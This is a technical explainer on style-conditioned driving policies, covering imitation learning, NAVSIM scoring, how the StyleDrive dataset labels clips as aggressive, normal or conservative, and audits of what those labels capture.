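# Driving policies with selectable styles: what the labels mean and whether assertive settings are safe

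## What a selectable driving style is

A driving policy is the model in an automated car that turns sensor data and a route into a planned path, or directly into steering, throttle and brake commands. Two competent policies can drive differently. One might leave a long gap to the car in front and wait for a clear opening at a junction, while the other follows closely, takes the first adequate gap and changes lane to pass slow traffic. A selectable driving style lets the user or developer choose between these ways of driving without swapping the model. In cars on sale, the options are a menu of named profiles, such as Chill or Hurry. In research, the style is an extra input to the model, and researchers call a model with this input style-conditioned.

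For a long time, engineers built automated driving systems as pipelines, with separate modules for detecting objects, predicting their motion, planning a path and controlling the car. End-to-end driving optimises all of these steps for the final result. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) count a system as end-to-end when engineers optimise the whole mapping from inputs to path as a learned policy, even if the model has something like a map of the scene inside it.

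Most of these policies learn by imitation. Engineers record people driving, pair each moment's sensor data with what the driver did next, and adjust the model until its output comes close to the driver's. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, write the training problem as a search for the parameters θ that

minimise Σ ℓ( F(o; θ), a )

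where o is an observation, a is the action the driver took, F is the policy, ℓ measures the error, and the sum runs over all the recorded pairs. The method has a known weakness, which *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) sets out. Training minimises error in situations that the human driver reached. Once the policy drives by itself, its own small errors carry the car into situations that no human demonstrated, and there the errors can compound.

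### One scene, several drivers

The formula also assumes that the observation fully explains the action. Codevilla and colleagues point out that this fails at any intersection, since the camera image does not determine whether the driver wants to turn left or go straight. The assumption also fails when drivers differ in style. *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that datasets combine many drivers who accelerate, brake and interact differently in the same scene, so a model that does not tell them apart receives contradictory targets.

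Suppose a car is waiting to turn across oncoming traffic and the gap is just big enough. Half of the recorded drivers go, and after four seconds they are 24 metres along the turn. The other half wait and are still at 0. If the model must output one path and training penalises the square of its error, the best output is the average, 12 metres, which leaves the car in the oncoming lane. The mean penalty there is 144, compared with 288 for either going or waiting.

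The numbers here are invented, but published papers describe the same failure. Guan and colleagues warn that a policy which regresses to the recorded path can average over waiting, creeping and proceeding at this kind of turn. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) gives the example of an obstacle that experts sometimes pass on the left and sometimes on the right. It attributes the problem to the training objective, because some measures of mismatch favour covering every demonstrated route, and the fitted policy then interpolates between them. In the driving experiments of *InfoGAIL* (2017), a model that had not yet separated passing on the left from passing on the right was likely to collide or leave the lane. An older method, which could not separate the two, passed on the right and then swung the car suddenly to the left.

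Newer planners avoid the averaging by generating several candidate paths. *CausalDrive* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first predicts where the car would go on an empty road, using the map, the route command and the car's own motion. A second model then samples corrections for the surrounding traffic, which may mean following, yielding or overtaking, and a ranker picks the candidate with the highest predicted benchmark score. Nobody can choose whether the car yields or overtakes, because the ranker selects the path.

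Conditioning does give a choice. Write p(path | scene) for the probability of each path given the scene. A pool of mixed drivers makes this a blend:

p(path | scene) = Σ p(style | scene) × p(path | scene, style)

with the sum running over the styles. In the turning example the two weights are one half each. A style-conditioned policy learns the last factor by itself, p(path | scene, style). With the input "assertive" the training target is the 24-metre path, with "conservative" it is to stay put, and no input calls for 12 metres.

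Codevilla and colleagues took this step for route commands such as "turn right at the next intersection", which they fed to the network during training and again when it drove. They found that a network can ignore a command it receives alongside the image, so they built a second version in which the command switches between separate output branches. A style input can replace the command, but the network can ignore that too. Style is also harder to label than a turn, which is visible in the recording. Nobody wrote the style down, and the car's path may not reveal it. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a car moves into the next lane, and the driver may be preparing to turn left or may be going straight on aggressively.

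### What "assertive" can change

A developer can make a car more assertive by changing one or more aspects of how it drives. The simplest is speed relative to the limit. Another is time headway, the number of seconds between the vehicle ahead passing a point and one's own vehicle reaching it. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a headway of two seconds is about 60 metres of road, and one second is about 30. The developer can also change how hard the car accelerates and brakes, and how abruptly, which is measured as jerk, the rate of change of acceleration. An assertive car also accepts smaller gaps when it merges or turns across traffic, and it changes lane more readily to pass a slower vehicle.

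A car can drive smoothly and still stay close to others. Zheng and colleagues measure harshness (peak acceleration, peak braking and jerk) separately from closeness to others. Their measures of closeness are headway, the distances to objects and to vulnerable road users, and time to collision, which is the number of seconds until two road users would meet if both kept their present motion. Even these measures can disagree. On a motorway, a car 10 metres behind another at the same speed has a headway of a third of a second but no time to collision, because the two would never meet. The gap becomes dangerous when the leader brakes. Readers therefore can't tell from the label "more assertive" alone which risk went up, or by how much.

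### Presets and conditioned policies

A style menu can sit on top of two quite different mechanisms. In the simpler one the planner is a set of rules with adjustable numbers, and each profile is a preset of those numbers. The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following another car, shows how this works. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) uses it as a baseline for learned drivers. With the symbols shortened, it is

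acceleration = A × [ 1 − (v / V)⁴ − (D / d)² ]

where v is the present speed, V the desired speed, d the present gap, D the desired gap and A the maximum acceleration. Take a car at 25 metres per second, 50 metres behind another at the same speed. A cautious preset might have A = 1 m/s², V = 28 m/s and D = 50 m, and the formula then gives −0.64 m/s²: the car eases off. An assertive preset with A = 2, V = 33 and D = 25 gives +0.84, and the car closes up. (The values are illustrative.)

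The preset changed three numbers, so anyone can see what it did. An engineer can also set a minimum for D that no profile can go below. However, a preset can change only behaviour that has a parameter. If creeping forward at a blind junction has no parameter, every profile does it the same way. In *StyleDrive*, a benchmark built on clips labelled aggressive, normal or conservative, Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025) object that earlier personalisation of modular systems was limited to isolated tasks such as car following, merging or lane changing.

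A conditioned policy takes the style as an input to the learned model, together with the scene. Hao and colleagues encode the style as a vector of three numbers, one for each label, in which the chosen label is 1 and the others are 0. They join this vector to the features from which the network computes the path. The style can therefore affect anything the policy does, including things that no engineer thought to list, but there is no table showing what each style changes. The 1 in the first position means whatever the clips with that label had in common. If the "aggressive" clips came mostly from open roads, the setting will partly reflect that too. An engineer has to find out what the styles do by running the policy with each one on the same scenes. A manufacturer can also combine the two mechanisms by putting fixed limits around a conditioned policy, and the name on the menu does not show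 which mechanism the car uses.

Early research on learned styles looked for an alternative to setting parameters by hand, which is slow. *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration* proposed that an expert drive and the system configure itself from the demonstration. One way to do this is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain the observed driving. According to *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style* (2022), Abbeel and Ng had used it to learn five driving styles in a highway simulation, assuming that the driver's goals were a weighted sum of known features. *Learning driving styles for autonomous vehicles from demonstration* (Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard, 2015) applied the idea to real highway driving and obtained distinct mean acceleration and jerk for two users. The test was small, but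 it showed that one method could produce different driving styles. The motive was comfort, because some passengers might like sporty driving with high accelerations. By 2021, testers of Tesla's driver-assistance software could pick a style by name from a menu of Chill, Average and Assertive.

### How researchers score a plan

Much of the research on style-conditioned policies reports results on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded real scenes. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, describe a deliberately limited simulation. The policy receives the scene once and commits to a path for four seconds. A simulated car follows that path while all other road users repeat what they did in the recording. The resulting score, PDMS (named after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner), runs from 0 to 1, though papers often print it as a percentage:

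PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

- NC (no collisions) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner with full knowledge of the scene could safely cover, with a ceiling of 1.
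- TTC is 1, and drops to 0 if the time to collision falls below a threshold at any step.
- C (comfort) compares acceleration and jerk with fixed limits.

In the junction example, suppose waiting earns 0.6 for progress and full marks for the rest. The score is (3 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.83. Going makes full progress, but if it breaches the time-to-collision threshold, the score is (5 + 0 + 2) / 12 = 0.58. Going with the margin intact scores 1, and going and hitting someone scores 0. The weights determine how much lost time and lost margin lower the score, and a developer can change them. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) reports that the driving model Qwen-Drive uses weights of 6, 4 and 2 instead of 5, 5 and 2. With those weights, waiting scores 0.80 and going in breach of the threshold scores 0.67, so the advantage of waiting shrinks from 0.25 to 0.13.

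The formula applies to one scene at a time, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against using it on averages. For example, in Dauner and colleagues' results, applying the formula to the average subscores of TransFuser, a widely used baseline policy, gives 80.1, but its actual PDMS is 84.0. The human drivers in the same comparison scored 94.8 out of 100 and lost almost all of the other 5.2 points on progress. A policy can therefore beat the human score by travelling further in four seconds than the person did.

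PDMS has some gaps that matter for judging an assertive setting. It does not measure headway or compare speed with the posted limit. The replayed traffic never brakes for a car that cuts in, though an assertive merge often depends on another driver braking. PDMS also does not count some collisions as the tested car's fault when another vehicle hits it from behind. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that the scene behind the car therefore has little effect on the score.

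A closed-loop test fills part of this gap. The policy drives step by step in a simulator, where its actions change what it meets next and other vehicles may react. A common closed-loop benchmark is Bench2Drive, which runs 220 short routes in the simulator CARLA. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared Bench2Drive with NAVSIM and found that they rank methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, though on only eight methods. The clearest exception was SafeDrive, a cautious method that had the best collision score of the eight and came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, the version of the Bench2Drive score used in this comparison excludes slow driving, which is reported separately. The agreement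 between the rankings also isn't evidence about style as such, since the study compared different methods, not one policy at several settings.

Neither kind of test includes the person in the driver's seat. Profiles reach the public mainly in Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human remains the driver and must supervise. That person chooses the setting and has to catch the system's mistakes, and a shorter headway or a tighter gap leaves less time to do so. People in the next lane share the risk without having chosen the setting. Whether a manufacturer should offer an assertive profile depends on how much risk it adds and who is responsible for that risk. Working that out first requires knowing what the label means: which features of recorded driving led to a clip being tagged "aggressive", and whether those features come from the driver or the road.

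## How recorded driving is given style labels

Researchers either add style labels after the driving is recorded or arrange the recording so that they know the style in advance. Hao and colleagues took the first approach for StyleDrive, labelling nearly 30,000 clips from OpenScene, a large collection of real driving, as aggressive, normal or conservative. More than 16 people in Singapore and the United States drove the cars, but the labels ignore who was driving, so the same person can be labelled aggressive at one junction and conservative at the next.

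### From the map to a first label

Hao and colleagues first sorted the clips by place. They edited the digital maps by hand to mark areas that the originals did not separate, including merging zones, roundabouts, rural roads near Pittsburgh, and the internal roads of hotels, hospitals, casinos and airports. They then matched each clip to the map and assigned it to one of eleven road situations.

Because a map does not show who else was on the road, the researchers used Video-LLaMA3, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. They fine-tuned it in less than eight GPU-hours on about 268,000 examples from LingoQA, a set of road videos with questions and answers. The model then answered questions about each clip, such as whether a car was ahead in the same lane, whether a vehicle was merging and whether pedestrians were in the way. The next step used these answers as its scene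 facts.

The first style label comes from written rules based on the car's average speed, peak acceleration, variation in acceleration, change of heading (yaw) and distance from other road users. The team also fitted a straight line and a curve to the speed over time to tell whether the car was speeding up, slowing down or doing one after the other. If there was a vehicle ahead, they calculated how much of the clip the car was following too closely for its speed, and how much it left a generous gap.

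Hao and colleagues set separate thresholds for each situation, based on how the recorded drivers behaved in it, and experts then adjusted them. "Aggressive" therefore means roughly that the car was fast, abrupt or close by the standards of these drivers in that situation. Nobody checked the thresholds against crash data or traffic law. The paper gives very few of the threshold values, so readers can't recompute the labels from it.

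### One rule in full

The rule for merging shows how the scene facts and the motion combine:

- If other traffic is present at the merge, the clip is aggressive when average speed is high, peak acceleration is high, or the car is speeding up.
- If there is no such traffic, the clip is aggressive only when average speed or peak acceleration is high.
- The clip is conservative when average speed is low, with or without traffic.
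- Everything else is normal.

If a car speeds up gently from 8 to 10 metres per second on an empty road, the clip is labelled normal, assuming the car stays between the low and high thresholds, which the paper does not give. With traffic at the merge, the same movement is labelled aggressive. This makes some sense, since speeding up towards a contested gap is more forceful than speeding up alone. But drivers joining a faster road are supposed to speed up, and the rule does not distinguish this from forceful driving. The label also depends on the vision-language model identifying the traffic correctly. If it reports a merging vehicle that was not there, a normal clip is labelled aggressive.

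The supplement doesn't make clear which car this rule applies to. The rule's heading puts the labelled car on the main road, but the text below describes it joining from a side road. The next rule has the opposite mismatch. This matters for the low-speed test because a slow car may be making room for someone if it is on the main road, but may just be waiting for a gap if it is on the side road.

The criteria for labelling a clip aggressive differ by situation. The other merging rule requires both high speed and high peak acceleration. A crosswalk clip needs only one of high speed, high peak acceleration, uneven acceleration or rising speed. However, if the average speed is well below the usual, for example under 2 metres per second, the crosswalk clip is labelled conservative regardless of the other signs. A clip of a driver who has stopped for pedestrians is therefore labelled conservative,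 however they usually drive. An abrupt lane change is labelled aggressive if there is a vehicle behind in the target lane. If there isn't, the car must also be going fast.

The share of aggressive clips also varies a good deal between situations. The shares below combine the situation breakdown in Hao and colleagues' 2026 conference version with the style counts in their supplement.

| Road situation | Share of all clips | Labelled aggressive |
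|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 52.2% | 10.8% |
| Internal roads (hotels, hospitals and similar) | 14.9% | 37.3% |
| Protected intersections (signals or stop signs) | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| Crosswalks | 5.9% | 14.7% |
| Unprotected intersections | 4.6% | 12.2% |
| Merging, labelled car on main road | 2.8% | 7.1% |
| Merging, labelled car on side road | 2.5% | 13.8% |
| Lane changes | 1.2% | 32.4% |
| Countryside roads | 1.0% | 6.2% |
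| Roundabout entrances | 0.5% | 8.6% |
| Inside roundabouts | 0.1% | 8.6% |

Multiplying the two columns shows that internal roads supply more than a third of the aggressive examples, about as many as lane following, which has three and a half times as many clips. In one illustrated case on an internal road, Hao and colleagues describe the aggressive driver as ignoring the possibility that a pedestrian might suddenly appear. The clip could get this label without a pedestrian appearing, because the label reflects a judgement about how carefully people ought to drive in such places.

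By contrast, about a third of lane changes are labelled aggressive, but lane changes make up only 1.2% of the 30,000 clips, or about 360, so the dataset has fewer than 120 examples of an aggressive lane change. Someone who picks an assertive profile in a car would probably expect it to change lanes more readily, yet this is one of the behaviours for which StyleDrive has the least data. In a later statistical audit, Zheng and colleagues concluded that the labels mostly describe speed and scene.

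### Combining the rules with the model's opinion

The second label comes from the same vision-language model, which this time receives the video together with the scene facts and the motion measurements. It judges, for example, whether the car appears cautious given how pedestrians are moving, and whether the car is merging assertively or yielding. This step is meant to catch things that fixed rules miss. But the model was fine-tuned on questions about road scenes, and Hao and colleagues do not mention training it on human ratings of style. What it labels "assertive" therefore depends mostly on its general training.

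Before settling how to combine the two labels, the team compared them by hand. Both sources often recognised aggressive driving, and when they disagreed, each caught real cases that the other had missed. The model was worse at telling conservative from normal driving, especially at low speed. The team therefore chose an asymmetric rule:

- aggressive if either source gives "aggressive";
- conservative only if both give "conservative";
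- normal in all other cases.

Five of the nine possible pairs of labels give a final label of "aggressive", three give "normal" and one gives "conservative". If one source labels a clip "aggressive" and the other "conservative", the final label is "aggressive", not "normal", unless a human reviewer changes it. Reviewers checked edge cases at the end, but the paper does not report how many clips they checked or changed.

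This rule can strongly affect the labels, as an example with invented error rates shows. Suppose each source wrongly flags 10% of clips as aggressive, and the errors are independent. The probability that neither source wrongly flags a clip is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the "either" rule wrongly flags 19%. If each source also recognises 70% of the truly conservative clips, again independently, both recognise the same clip with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The "both" rule therefore labels 49% of these clips conservative and most of the rest normal.

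The choice of rule affects the share of correct labels more than is apparent from these figures. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 clips are truly aggressive and 100 are truly conservative, and that the same rates apply to both styles. The "either" rule would correctly label 91 clips as aggressive but would also give that label to 171 others, so only about a third of the clips labeled aggressive would be correct. The "both" rule would correctly label 49 clips as conservative and mislabel 9 others, so 84% of the conservative labels would be correct.

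The two sources' errors are unlikely to be independent, because both rely on the same scene facts and motion measurements. If the model wrongly reports a merging vehicle, both the rules and the model's own judgement can be wrong as a result. If the errors overlapped completely, combining the sources would wrongly flag 10% and keep 70%, the same as using one source alone. The real figures probably lie between these extremes. The final dataset is 14.6% aggressive, 79.8% normal and 5.5% conservative, according to the conference version by Hao and colleagues. Two independent sources that each wrongly flag 10% would produce more false flags than that 14.6%, so this case is ruled out unless the reviewers removed many aggressive labels.

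The asymmetry may make sense in a system that warns of dangerous driving, where a false alarm may be less harmful than a miss. But if the labels are used to train an assertive setting, false flags put ordinary driving into the aggressive class, and the setting would be less assertive than its name suggests. The conservative class should contain fewer mislabeled clips, but it has only about 1,650 clips in total. Hao and colleagues also tried more than three levels and often got ambiguous or overlapping labels.

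### Acted styles and driver identity

A simpler way to get labels is to ask people to drive in a certain style. Romera, Bergasa and Arroyo (2016) did this for UAH-DriveSet, which they present in *Need data for driver behaviour analysis?*. Six drivers, each in a different vehicle, performed normal, drowsy and aggressive driving on a motorway and a secondary road, for more than 500 minutes in total. The researchers assigned one label to each whole trip, and the driver decided what it meant in practice. Because the same person drives the same car in more than one style, researchers can compare the styles directly. However, drivers may exaggerate when acting out a style. Someone asked to drive aggressively may brake hard because they think aggressive drivers do that, while a habitually impatient driver might mostly follow too closely.

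Other datasets record only who was driving, without a style label. One of these, PDB (2025), has 12 drivers and 451 minutes of driving, according to a comparison of datasets in *DriveDNA* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026). All 12 drove the same vehicle on the same route in the same lighting, so differences between them are hard to attribute to the car or the road. Labelling by driver also means that nobody has to decide what counts as aggressive. However, a policy trained on these labels can imitate a particular driver but has no "assertive" setting until someone decides which drivers count as assertive.

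Wang, Li and Zhou's own dataset is much larger, with 975 hours of human driving by 465 drivers in 115 vehicle models, recorded by windscreen-mounted devices in everyday use. At this scale the cars and roads vary, so a model that seems to recognise a driver may have recognised the vehicle or the commute instead. They therefore define style as a stable pattern in how a particular driver moves the car under comparable conditions. They test for it with 14,868 pairs of recordings matched on vehicle model, type of situation and speed, and on headway where it applies. The task is to tell whether both recordings in a pair come from the same driver.

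On drivers not seen in training, the study's learned models scored 0.935 and its classical descriptors 0.707, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under matched conditions, the classical descriptors fell close to guessing, while the learned models still carried information about the driver. StyleDrive's rules use simple summaries such as average speed and peak acceleration. These are probably similar to the classical descriptors, so they too may reveal little about the driver once the situation is held constant. However, the study does not test StyleDrive's labels, and a rule can describe a clip correctly without identifying the driver.

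DriveDNA also tags individual clips. It divides the recordings into 60-second windows and tags eight short-term behaviours, including close following and hard braking. A window counts as "high" on a behaviour if it is above the 80th percentile for the same type of situation, and "low" if it is below the 20th. Roughly a fifth of windows are therefore high on each behaviour, however calmly everyone drives. The paper describes the tags as weak labels of short-term behaviour and explicitly not as labels of style. In a human check of 240 windows, agreement was 93%.

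A simulator allows a closer comparison, because every driver can face much the same traffic. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) criticizes StyleDrive for having only three categories, and instead labels its recordings by driver. Its dataset, *Person2Drive*, contains several drives by each anonymous participant in the CARLA simulator, under shared or comparable settings. Simulated driving loses some realism, because collisions hurt nobody and people may therefore take gaps they would refuse on a real road.

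### Asking drivers to rate themselves

Researchers can also ask people how aggressively they drive. For *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) recorded 30 people in a motion simulator on a two-lane highway with light traffic. Each had filled in the Aggressive Driving Behavior Scale, a questionnaire with scores from 11 to 55. The team trained a network to summarise each person's driving in three numbers and to predict their questionnaire score from those numbers. The label therefore applies to the person rather than to a particular stretch of driving, and "aggressive" is defined by the drivers' own answers. Four of the participants were professionals who also acted out an aggressive and a cautious style, so the training data includes both habitual and acted driving.

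The researchers then looked at how a second group of 24 people drove. Those placed higher on the learned aggressiveness scale drove faster (a correlation of 0.49), changed lanes more often (0.47) and left a shorter time gap to the car ahead when changing lanes (−0.46). The smallest distance they left to the vehicle ahead was not significantly related to their position on the scale. The researchers suggest that on an open two-lane road, an impatient driver overtakes instead of following closely. In heavy traffic, the same person might tailgate. How a questionnaire score relates to the car's movement therefore depends on the road where the researchers collected the data.

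Another problem with self-ratings is that drivers may judge themselves by a different standard from an observer's. For *100 Drivers, 2200 km*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sent 100 people around the same 22-kilometre route in Changchun, China, in the same car. Afterwards each driver and an expert who had sat in the car rated the driver's aggressiveness from 1 to 5. At level 3 the driver obeys safety rules but occasionally seeks some excitement, and at level 4 the driver occasionally breaks those rules. About half of the drivers put themselves at level 3 in the city, and most rated themselves higher for the highway, but the expert's ratings hardly changed. The researchers attribute this to drivers comparing their highway driving with their own city driving, while the expert compared drivers with one another.

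Zhang and colleagues averaged each person's two ratings and rounded to a whole number to get a single label. In their example, ratings of 1 and 2 become a 2, so halves round up. Like StyleDrive's fusion rule, this shifts labels towards the aggressive end when the ratings disagree. In the final labels, nobody is at level 1, 12 people are at level 2, 46 at level 3, 35 at level 4 and 7 at level 5. More than half of the participants drove a bus, a taxi or a ride-hailing car for a living, so these proportions are weak evidence about ordinary motorists.

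*Drive My Way* (2026) also uses questionnaires, in which its thirty drivers gave their demographic details, driving history and usual reasons for driving, such as commuting or leisure. The answers form a profile of each driver, with no aggressiveness score. The paper criticises datasets whose style labels are inferred afterwards from coarse vision-language reasoning or rules of thumb, a description that fits StyleDrive's two sources. But a developer who knows that somebody commutes still doesn't know how closely that person follows the car ahead, so the link between profile and behaviour has to come from the recorded driving.

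### Letting the data form the groups

Clustering, which needs no questionnaire or actor, uses an algorithm to group recordings with similar speeds, gaps and accelerations. A researcher then examines the groups and names them. The researcher also usually chooses the measurements and often the number of groups. If the recordings come from different roads, the group named "aggressive" may just be motorway driving. Zhang and colleagues point out that such studies on public trajectory data have no true labels to check the results against.

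*Driving Style Recognition Like an Expert Using Semantic Privileged Information* (2025) combines rules with this statistical approach. It first picks out aggressive car-following samples using thresholds on speed and time to collision. It then assumes that moderate drivers are the majority and form a dense core in the data. It labels 183 samples aggressive (29%), 307 moderate and 138 conservative (22%). In StyleDrive's lane-following clips, 10.8% are aggressive and 4.1% are conservative. "Aggressive" can therefore mean the top tenth of one dataset and nearly the top third of another. This doesn't prove that either set of thresholds is wrong, because the recordings differ as well as the methods.

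### Why it matters whether the tag belongs to a clip or a person

A policy learns different behavior from person-level tags than from clip-level tags. Suppose, using invented rates, that assertive people go through a tight gap at a junction 60% of the time and cautious people 30%. With person-level tags, the policy learns those rates, so choosing "assertive" doubles the chance that the car goes. With clip-level tags, a clip may be labeled aggressive because the car went through the gap. The aggressive clips then show cars that went and the conservative clips show cars that waited, so the policy learns rates close to 100% and 0%.

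StyleDrive's labels are of the second kind, since its rules use the car's own movement in the clip. A setting trained on them could differ more sharply from the neighbouring setting than real drivers differ from one another. Person-level labels have the opposite problem, because an assertive driver spends much of the day stopped at lights or following traffic like everybody else, and that driving is labelled assertive too. The policy needs many hours from each driver to pick out the moments when style made a difference, but the median driver in DriveDNA contributed 20 minutes with the car moving.

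## What the style labels encode

StyleDrive's rules label a clip by what the car did in it, so the label should at least describe the driving. To check this, Zheng and colleagues grouped the recorded human paths in NAVSIM's test set by StyleDrive label and measured how much the groups differed in acceleration, braking, jerk and distance from other road users. For comparison, they grouped a second set of paths by driver. Most of these drivers were trained planners, which limits what the comparison can show about people.

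### Measuring harshness and closeness

The audit condenses Zheng and colleagues' measures of harshness and closeness into two indices. H, for harshness, combines peak acceleration, peak braking, and jerk both along the car's path and sideways. The researchers also call it assertiveness, though it leaves out speed, headway and readiness to take a gap. P, for proximity, combines the four measures of closeness in time and distance.

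To put these measures on one scale, the researchers take each driver's median over the scenes and compute

z = (driver's median − human median) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the medians across eight policies: recorded human driving, the team's own base planner and six planners from earlier research. H is the average of the four z values for harshness. P is the average of the four for proximity with the sign reversed, so smaller gaps give a higher score. Recorded human driving scores 0 on both by definition.

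DiffusionDriveV2 is the harshest of the six earlier planners. Its median peak acceleration is 2.04 m/s², compared with 0.24 for the human drivers. The eight medians have a σ of 0.69, so z is about 2.6. Its z values on the other three harshness measures are 2.4, 2.5 and 3.3, and its H is the average of all four, 2.70.

P is harder to interpret. DiffusionDriveV2 has a shorter headway than the human drivers (3.42 seconds against 3.79) and a shorter time to collision (3.92 against 4.39), but it stays further from the nearest object (4.92 metres against 4.53) and from vulnerable road users (12.61 against 12.06). These differences nearly cancel, so P is −0.15, slightly roomier than human driving, even though the planner follows more closely in time. Zheng and colleagues call P preliminary and note that open roads with little interaction dominate the test set. Before scoring style, they also discard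 paths that fail NAVSIM's safety and progress checks, so neither index captures the most dangerous driving.

### Labels compared with drivers

The first three rows below are effect sizes, the share of the variation between paths that is associated with the grouping. An effect size is 0 if every group has the same average and 1 if all the paths within each group are identical.

| Measure | StyleDrive label | Driver identity |
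|---|---|---|
| Peak acceleration | 0.006 | 0.275 |
| Peak braking | 0.012 | 0.287 |
| H (harshness) | 0.063 | 0.270 |
| Added to H once the scene is known | 0.037 | 0.232 |
| Added to P once the scene is known | 0.000 | 0.065 |

For the last two rows, Zheng and colleagues first used a regression to predict each index from the scene alone, using the type of situation, whether the car was turning, whether there was a vehicle ahead, and the road. They then added the label or the driver and recorded how much more of the variation the regression explained. The label explained another 3.7% of the variation in H and nothing measurable in P.

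The labels are more closely related to speed than to harshness, with an effect size of 0.088 for average speed. When the researchers sorted the clips into six speed bands, the association between band and label was 0.34, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Among clips labelled conservative, the median speed is 0.45 metres per second, slower than a walk, and 77.5% are nearly stationary (under 2 metres per second). Zheng and colleagues also report a figure of 87% for fully stopped scenes, apparently the share of such scenes labelled conservative. Waiting at a red light is very weak evidence that a driver is cautious. A policy that learns "conservative" mostly from such clips may learn to stand still rather than to leave a longer gap.

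The result for peak acceleration is surprisingly low, because StyleDrive's rules use peak acceleration to assign the labels, which should itself create some association. One likely reason is that the thresholds differ between situations. An acceleration that counts as high on a hotel's internal road may be ordinary on a main road, so pooling all the clips weakens the association. The regression corrects for this only in part, because it lets average harshness differ between situations but, unless it includes interactions, estimates a single effect for each label across all of them. The vision-language model can also label a clip "aggressive" on its own, whatever the accelerometer shows.

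The labels also explain less of the variation when one group is small. Suppose 15% of clips, roughly StyleDrive's aggressive share, are harsher than the rest by 0.73 of the standard deviation within each group. That difference is fairly clear, but the grouping would explain only about 6% of the variation, close to what the audit found for H. The same calculation for peak acceleration gives a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, which is small. So the labels may carry a moderate amount of information about overall harshness for a minority of clips, and almost none about how hard the car accelerates.

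### Sixteen drivers, one of them human

The right-hand column of the table shows that planners built by different teams produce paths with different amounts of acceleration and jerk. Zheng and colleagues read it as evidence that style belongs to the driver, but the 0.232 can't show that people differ from one another, because the audit counts everyone who drove the cars in the recordings as one driver. The rest of the sixteen drivers are planners from other research and Zheng and colleagues' own base model. Only eight of the sixteen are named.

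Two of the eight planners with published medians account for most of that difference. DiffusionDriveV2 has a median peak acceleration of 2.04 m/s² and GoalFlow 1.69, while the other four earlier planners are between 0.22 and 0.27, close to the human 0.24. Removing those two cuts the standard deviation of the medians from 0.69 to 0.11. DiffusionDriveV2's median jerk along the path is also about 14 times the human figure. Some of this may be roughness in how the planner generates a path rather than a driving style.

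The two columns also come from different trajectories. The label column uses recorded human paths, with one path and one label per scene. The planners all produce paths for the same scenes, so differences between them don't depend on who met which traffic. Where label and scene are correlated, the regression attributes their shared effect to the scene, which lowers the effect measured for the labels but hardly changes the one for the planners.

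Another, smaller mismatch is that the raw effect sizes for drivers are η², the uncorrected share of variation, while those for labels are ε², a name statisticians use for two quantities. One is η² with a correction for small samples, which would hardly matter with thousands of clips. The other uses ranks instead of the measured values, which would put the two columns on different scales.

The audit's claim that driver identity is several times as informative as the label is therefore unsupported, at least for human drivers. Its findings about speed are better supported because they rely only on the human recordings and StyleDrive's own labels.

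### The case for the labels

Hao and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the labels capture driving style. The first is a set of examples with similar starting positions. In one, three cars begin a left turn. After seven seconds, the car labelled aggressive has gone furthest, the one labelled normal is nearing the middle of the intersection, and the one labelled conservative has barely moved. Some of the examples contain no pedestrians or leading cars, so neither can explain the differences in those cases. The examples show that the labels can reflect real differences in driving, but because they were hand-picked, they don't show how often this happens.

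The second kind of evidence is path error, the distance in metres between the position a model predicts and the position the human driver reached. Hao and colleagues trained four models with and without the label as an input and averaged the errors at two, three and four seconds:

| Model | Without label | With label | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.167 | 1.001 | 14.2% |
| WoTE | 1.506 | 1.412 | 6.2% |
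| TransFuser | 1.032 | 1.006 | 2.5% |
| AD-MLP | 1.382 | 1.354 | 2.0% |

All four models improved, which would be unlikely if the labels were pure noise. DiffusionDrive has the strongest result, but it is an outlier. The version with labels also has extra layers, run twice, that merge the style input with the other features and then predict the path, so some of the gain could come from the layers themselves.

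Another experiment by Hao and colleagues suggests that this is a serious possibility. They took the DiffusionDrive model trained with labels and gave it the same label in every scene, regardless of how the recorded driver drove. They scored it with a modified PDMS whose limits depend on the style label. The original model scored 79.33 and the labelled version 84.10. With the label fixed, the labelled version scored 83.04 for aggressive, 83.52 for normal and 83.90 for conservative. At least 3.7 points of the 4.8-point gain therefore remained when the label carried no information about the scene. Training with labels may still have helped by separating contradictory examples, so the extra layers may not explain the whole gain.

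Hao and colleagues treat the fact that the correct labels beat every fixed one as evidence that the labels are reliable. The margin over "conservative" is 0.2 points. The modified score also compares the car's progress with the distance the recorded driver covered, so any input that carries information about that distance would raise the score. Their path-error results don't include fixed labels, so it is unknown how much of the fall from 1.167 to 1.001 would remain if the correct labels were compared with a fixed one.

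### A label computed from the answer

All four models have a more basic problem, known in machine learning as leakage, because their input contains a hint about the path they must predict. StyleDrive computes the label from the car's speed and acceleration in a clip, and the model then uses that label to predict the car's path in the same clip.

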